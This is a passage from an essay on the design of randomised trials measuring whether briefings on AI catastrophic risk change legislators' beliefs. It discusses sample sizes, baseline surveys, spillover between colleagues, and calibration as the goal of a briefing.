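ControlAI's advisers held roughly 160 meetings with UK parliamentarians in 16 months, or about ten a month. At that rate, meeting 195 willing MPs would take more than a year and a half, so many would wait a long time anyway. If the campaign drew lots for the order, it would give up only the freedom to meet the most promising people first.

Williamson and colleagues randomised the order in which six Sydney agencies started the intervention. Two agencies started in each of the first three six-month periods, and all six were surveyed every six months for 30 months. Every agency eventually took part in the intervention, which may be why all six agreed to join the study and stayed to the end. However, once the last two had started, no untreated group remained for comparison.

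Testing whether a briefing's effects last requires a comparison group that stays unbriefed for the whole follow-up period. The simplest way to do this is to pair similar MPs, such as two Labour backbenchers with no record on AI, and toss a coin to decide which one gets the briefing now and which gets it 12 months later. Both answer a baseline survey a few weeks before the first briefing and follow-up surveys one, six and 12 months after it. Briefers can work through the pairs gradually, since each pair has its own timetable.

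A university or polling company should run the surveys without the campaign's name on them, and the interviewers shouldn't know who has had a briefing. The participants must still consent to a study of what MPs think about emerging risks. MPs who later learned they had been tricked would have good reason to refuse future meetings.

The questions shouldn't hint at the right answer. "Do you agree that AI could cause human extinction?" encourages people to say yes. It is better to ask legislators to estimate the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, that AI causes a catastrophe of a stated size by a stated year, and to ask the same about pandemics and nuclear war. They could also rank several issues by importance, to measure salience, and choose between two opposing policies described at equal length.

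Alongside the surveys, researchers would count speeches, written questions, cosponsorships and signatures, using coders who don't know who was briefed. These records cover legislators who stop answering surveys. But they are a poor guide to belief, and most legislators will have no entries. In the trial in Congress, the offices introduced 2,029 pieces of legislation in six months, and only 108 of them were child and family bills with research language.

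### How many legislators it needs

Suppose 30 per cent of unbriefed legislators think AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, and a briefing raises this to 40 per cent. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (80 per cent power) and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The number needed in each group is then roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.6)}{(0.4 - 0.3)^2} \approx 355$$

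Each group would need more than half of the 650 MPs in the House of Commons, so there aren't enough MPs for two groups. If 30 per cent of MPs (195) took part, researchers could reliably detect only a rise of about 19 points or more. That participation rate is optimistic, since only 17 per cent of Dutch parliamentarians answered the survey mentioned earlier.

The baseline survey greatly reduces the sample a study needs. Much of the variation between legislators comes from views they held before anyone briefed them, and researchers who know those views can adjust for them. If answers to the same question at two times have a correlation of $\rho$, the required sample is multiplied by about $1-\rho^2$. With a correlation of 0.7, it falls from 355 to about 181.

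Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found that asking the same question before and after a treatment makes estimates more precise without biasing them. In the policy brief experiment, however, the placebo group formed more opinions after just answering questions. If legislators did the same, the control group would learn from the survey and the briefing would look less useful. Mixing the AI questions with others should reduce this problem.

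Pooling legislatures increases the numbers further. The table assumes a correlation of 0.7 and the same 30 per cent starting point. About 12 per cent of the savings officials whom Briscese and List invited took part, and the last row assumes the same participation rate for US state legislators.

| Who takes part | People in total | Smallest detectable rise | With a baseline survey |
|---|---|---|---|
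| 30% of UK MPs | 195 | 19 points | 14 points |
| 30% of UK and Canadian MPs | 298 | 16 points | 11 points |
| 12% of US state legislators | 876 | 9 points | 6 points |

Researchers would have to randomly assign people to briefings within each legislature and compare outcomes there before averaging the results. Otherwise they would confuse the effect of the briefing with differences between places such as Ottawa and Texas. The average could also hide that a briefing works in one country and fails in another.

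The figures in the table are for people who answer the survey, not those who sign up. In Sydney, 56 per cent of eligible staff responded on average. To get 195 answers at that rate, researchers would have to start with about 350 MPs.

Detecting smaller effects takes far more people. In the invented example near the start, a briefing had an immediate effect of 16 points, of which 4 remained after six months. With a baseline survey, the pooled UK and Canadian sample could detect the 16 points. Detecting the remaining 4 would take about 2,260 people per group, or 1,150 with a baseline survey. A small trial could find a clear effect at first and fail to detect one later, even if a quarter of the effect had lasted. It should report the range of effects consistent with its data instead of concluding that the effect disappeared.

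McKenzie (2012) explains in *Beyond baseline and follow-up* that more surveys also help, especially for answers that fluctuate. Averaging all three follow-ups would reduce the 355 to about 110 if the correlation between any two surveys were 0.7. But an average over a year can't show whether the effect faded during that year. Asking several similar questions in each survey and combining them into one score is better for measuring fading, because it reduces noise without combining results from different dates.

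The veterans experiments also got more data from each legislator by briefing them on some bills and not others, so that each legislator counted once per bill. This gave Zelizer's *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* over 2,000 observations from two experiments. A campaign could similarly brief each legislator on two of four subjects, such as loss of control, cyberattacks, biological weapons and protection for whistleblowers, then ask everyone about all four. This works less well if the subjects overlap, since a briefing on loss of control may also make a legislator worry more about cyberattacks.

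### When briefed members talk to colleagues

Spillover is the effect of a briefing on people who didn't attend. García Martínez wants as much of it as possible, so that awareness builds from one conversation to the next. But spillover that reaches the control group can narrow the gap between that group and the attendees, so the briefing's effect can seem to fade even if the attendees' beliefs haven't changed.

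Suppose a briefing raises support from 30 to 40 per cent and nobody who was briefed changes their mind afterwards. After a month, they haven't discussed it with colleagues in the control group, so support there is still 30 per cent and the measured effect is 10 points. By six months, these conversations have raised it to 34 per cent. The measured effect is now 6 points, so persistence appears to be 60 per cent, even though no one has forgotten anything and the briefing has persuaded more people.

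Evidence on the size of spillover is mixed. In Zelizer's two-year data, officemates gained nearly as much as the legislators he set out to inform. In the second year alone, the estimates were 6.4 points for officemates of legislators assigned to the staffer and 4.4 for officemates of those assigned to the advocate, each with a standard error of 3.0. The advocate's direct effect was 0.7 points. It would be odd if the advocate had influenced officemates more than the legislators he met, so chance probably explains part of the difference between 4.4 and 0.7.

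In an earlier experiment, researchers gave New Mexico legislators polling data on their constituents' views of a bill, and a later reanalysis concluded that the information had spread between legislators with similar politics. Coppock (2017) withdrew that conclusion in *Information Spillovers* because a coding error had treated all legislators as equally close to one another. The corrected estimate of the indirect effect could be anything from a 33-point fall to a 20-point rise, so the experiment was too small to show whether the information had spread.

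One solution is to randomly assign whole groups of legislators who talk to each other, such as officemates or members of the same party from the same region, to be briefed or not. This makes the estimate less precise because people in a group tend to think alike. With groups of ten and a modest similarity between members (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), the required sample grows by 45 per cent, from 355 to about 515 per arm. Another solution is to brief half the members of some groups and nobody in others. Comparing the unbriefed members in the two kinds of group then measures the spillover, because they differ only in whether their colleagues were briefed. Few parliaments are large enough to do this well.

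### Persuading or informing

A test of outreach needs a definition of success, and people who want better-informed legislators disagree about what counts as success. García Martínez wants to change minds. She argues that superintelligence can't be developed safely or controllably, that legislators are too busy to find the research themselves, and that months spent refining a detail can matter much less than talking to the people in power. She cites another advocate, known as Mass_Driver, who estimates that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate and thinks there should be more advocates than researchers. In December 2024, he met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers.

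If the danger is real and close, a legislator who waits for experts to agree may not act until after the important decisions have been made.

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration instead tries to inform. Crowley and colleagues describe it as a nonpartisan broker of scientific knowledge and note that researchers often deplore the use of research to win political arguments. Someone who prefers this approach could object that a one-sided briefing on a disputed forecast risks the briefer's credibility. A legislator who later hears a respected scientist call the risk negligible may feel misled and discount the next warning, even if it is better founded. Loud campaigning could also provoke companies to lobby harder.

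García Martínez offers a partial answer on trust, advising advocates to give every party the same message, say how certain they are of each claim and admit when a question is outside their expertise. Party made little difference to how her meetings went, and lawmakers from across the spectrum signed. But a briefer who is open about uncertainty should also mention that well-informed forecasters put the risk below 1 per cent. Those forecasters dispute the conclusion that "superintelligence cannot be developed safely". Stating it as fact might win more signatures in the short run, but it would leave legislators less prepared for opposing arguments.

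The objection that outreach provokes counter-lobbying is weaker. Technology companies had hundreds of lobbyists in Washington before ControlAI had briefed anyone in Congress, and the AI industry's super PACs copied a strategy that the cryptocurrency industry had already used. The companies would probably have spent the money anyway. If legislators otherwise hear only from companies, a warning from campaigners may even give them a more balanced picture.

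Polarisation is a more serious worry. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, describe how early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan before the parties divided over it. A campaign that became associated with one party could lose the other's attention for years. Recruiting supporters from several parties early, as ControlAI has done in Britain, can help, but events outside a campaign's control can still divide the parties.

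Officials who learn more about AI risk may only become better at arguing for what they already wanted. After the Sydney programme, the odds that staff reported using research to persuade others were five times as high (plausible range 1.5 to 17), but the trial in Congress found no such change in how much staff valued using research this way.

### Aiming for accuracy

Outreach groups often count greater alarm as success, but someone who already thought catastrophe was almost certain could become more alarmed and less accurate. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, members of the public spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, 79 per cent reported more concern and 80 per cent reported more support for federal regulation, which he presents as evidence that brief education works.

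Calibration is a better target. A person is well calibrated if the things she calls 10 per cent likely happen about 10 per cent of the time. Researchers can check this only with many forecasts whose outcomes become known, so they can't check it on forecasts of human extinction, which would happen at most once and leave no one to score them.

Using expert opinion as the benchmark doesn't solve the problem, because experts disagree so widely that choosing a benchmark means taking a side. The median estimate of Soares's Harvard audience rose from 50 to 70 per cent, moving further from both the median AI researcher's 5 per cent and the 20 per cent at which the concerned group finished in the adversarial collaboration. But if the true chance is above 60 per cent, the audience moved closer to it.

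Researchers can still measure whether a legislator understands the dispute. After a good briefing, she should know roughly how far apart the experts are, be able to explain why a sceptic and a worried expert disagree, and name something that would change her estimate of the risk. She might do all this without changing that estimate.

She could also make forecasts about the coming year, such as whether another AI company will report that an agent attacked an outside system. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between it and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If the event occurs, a forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25. Such questions reward attention to evidence, and legislators can answer them without taking a public position. They are a limited guide to beliefs about catastrophe, since the tournament's superforecasters and experts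 were about equally accurate on short-term questions but still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction.

The trial can help show whether a briefing informs legislators or just alarms them. A briefing that gives both sides should raise the risk estimates of some legislators who started near zero and lower those of some who started near certainty, whereas a purely alarming one should raise nearly everyone's. Extreme answers tend to move towards the middle when people answer a second time, even without a briefing, so researchers should compare each briefed legislator with unbriefed ones who started at a similar number.
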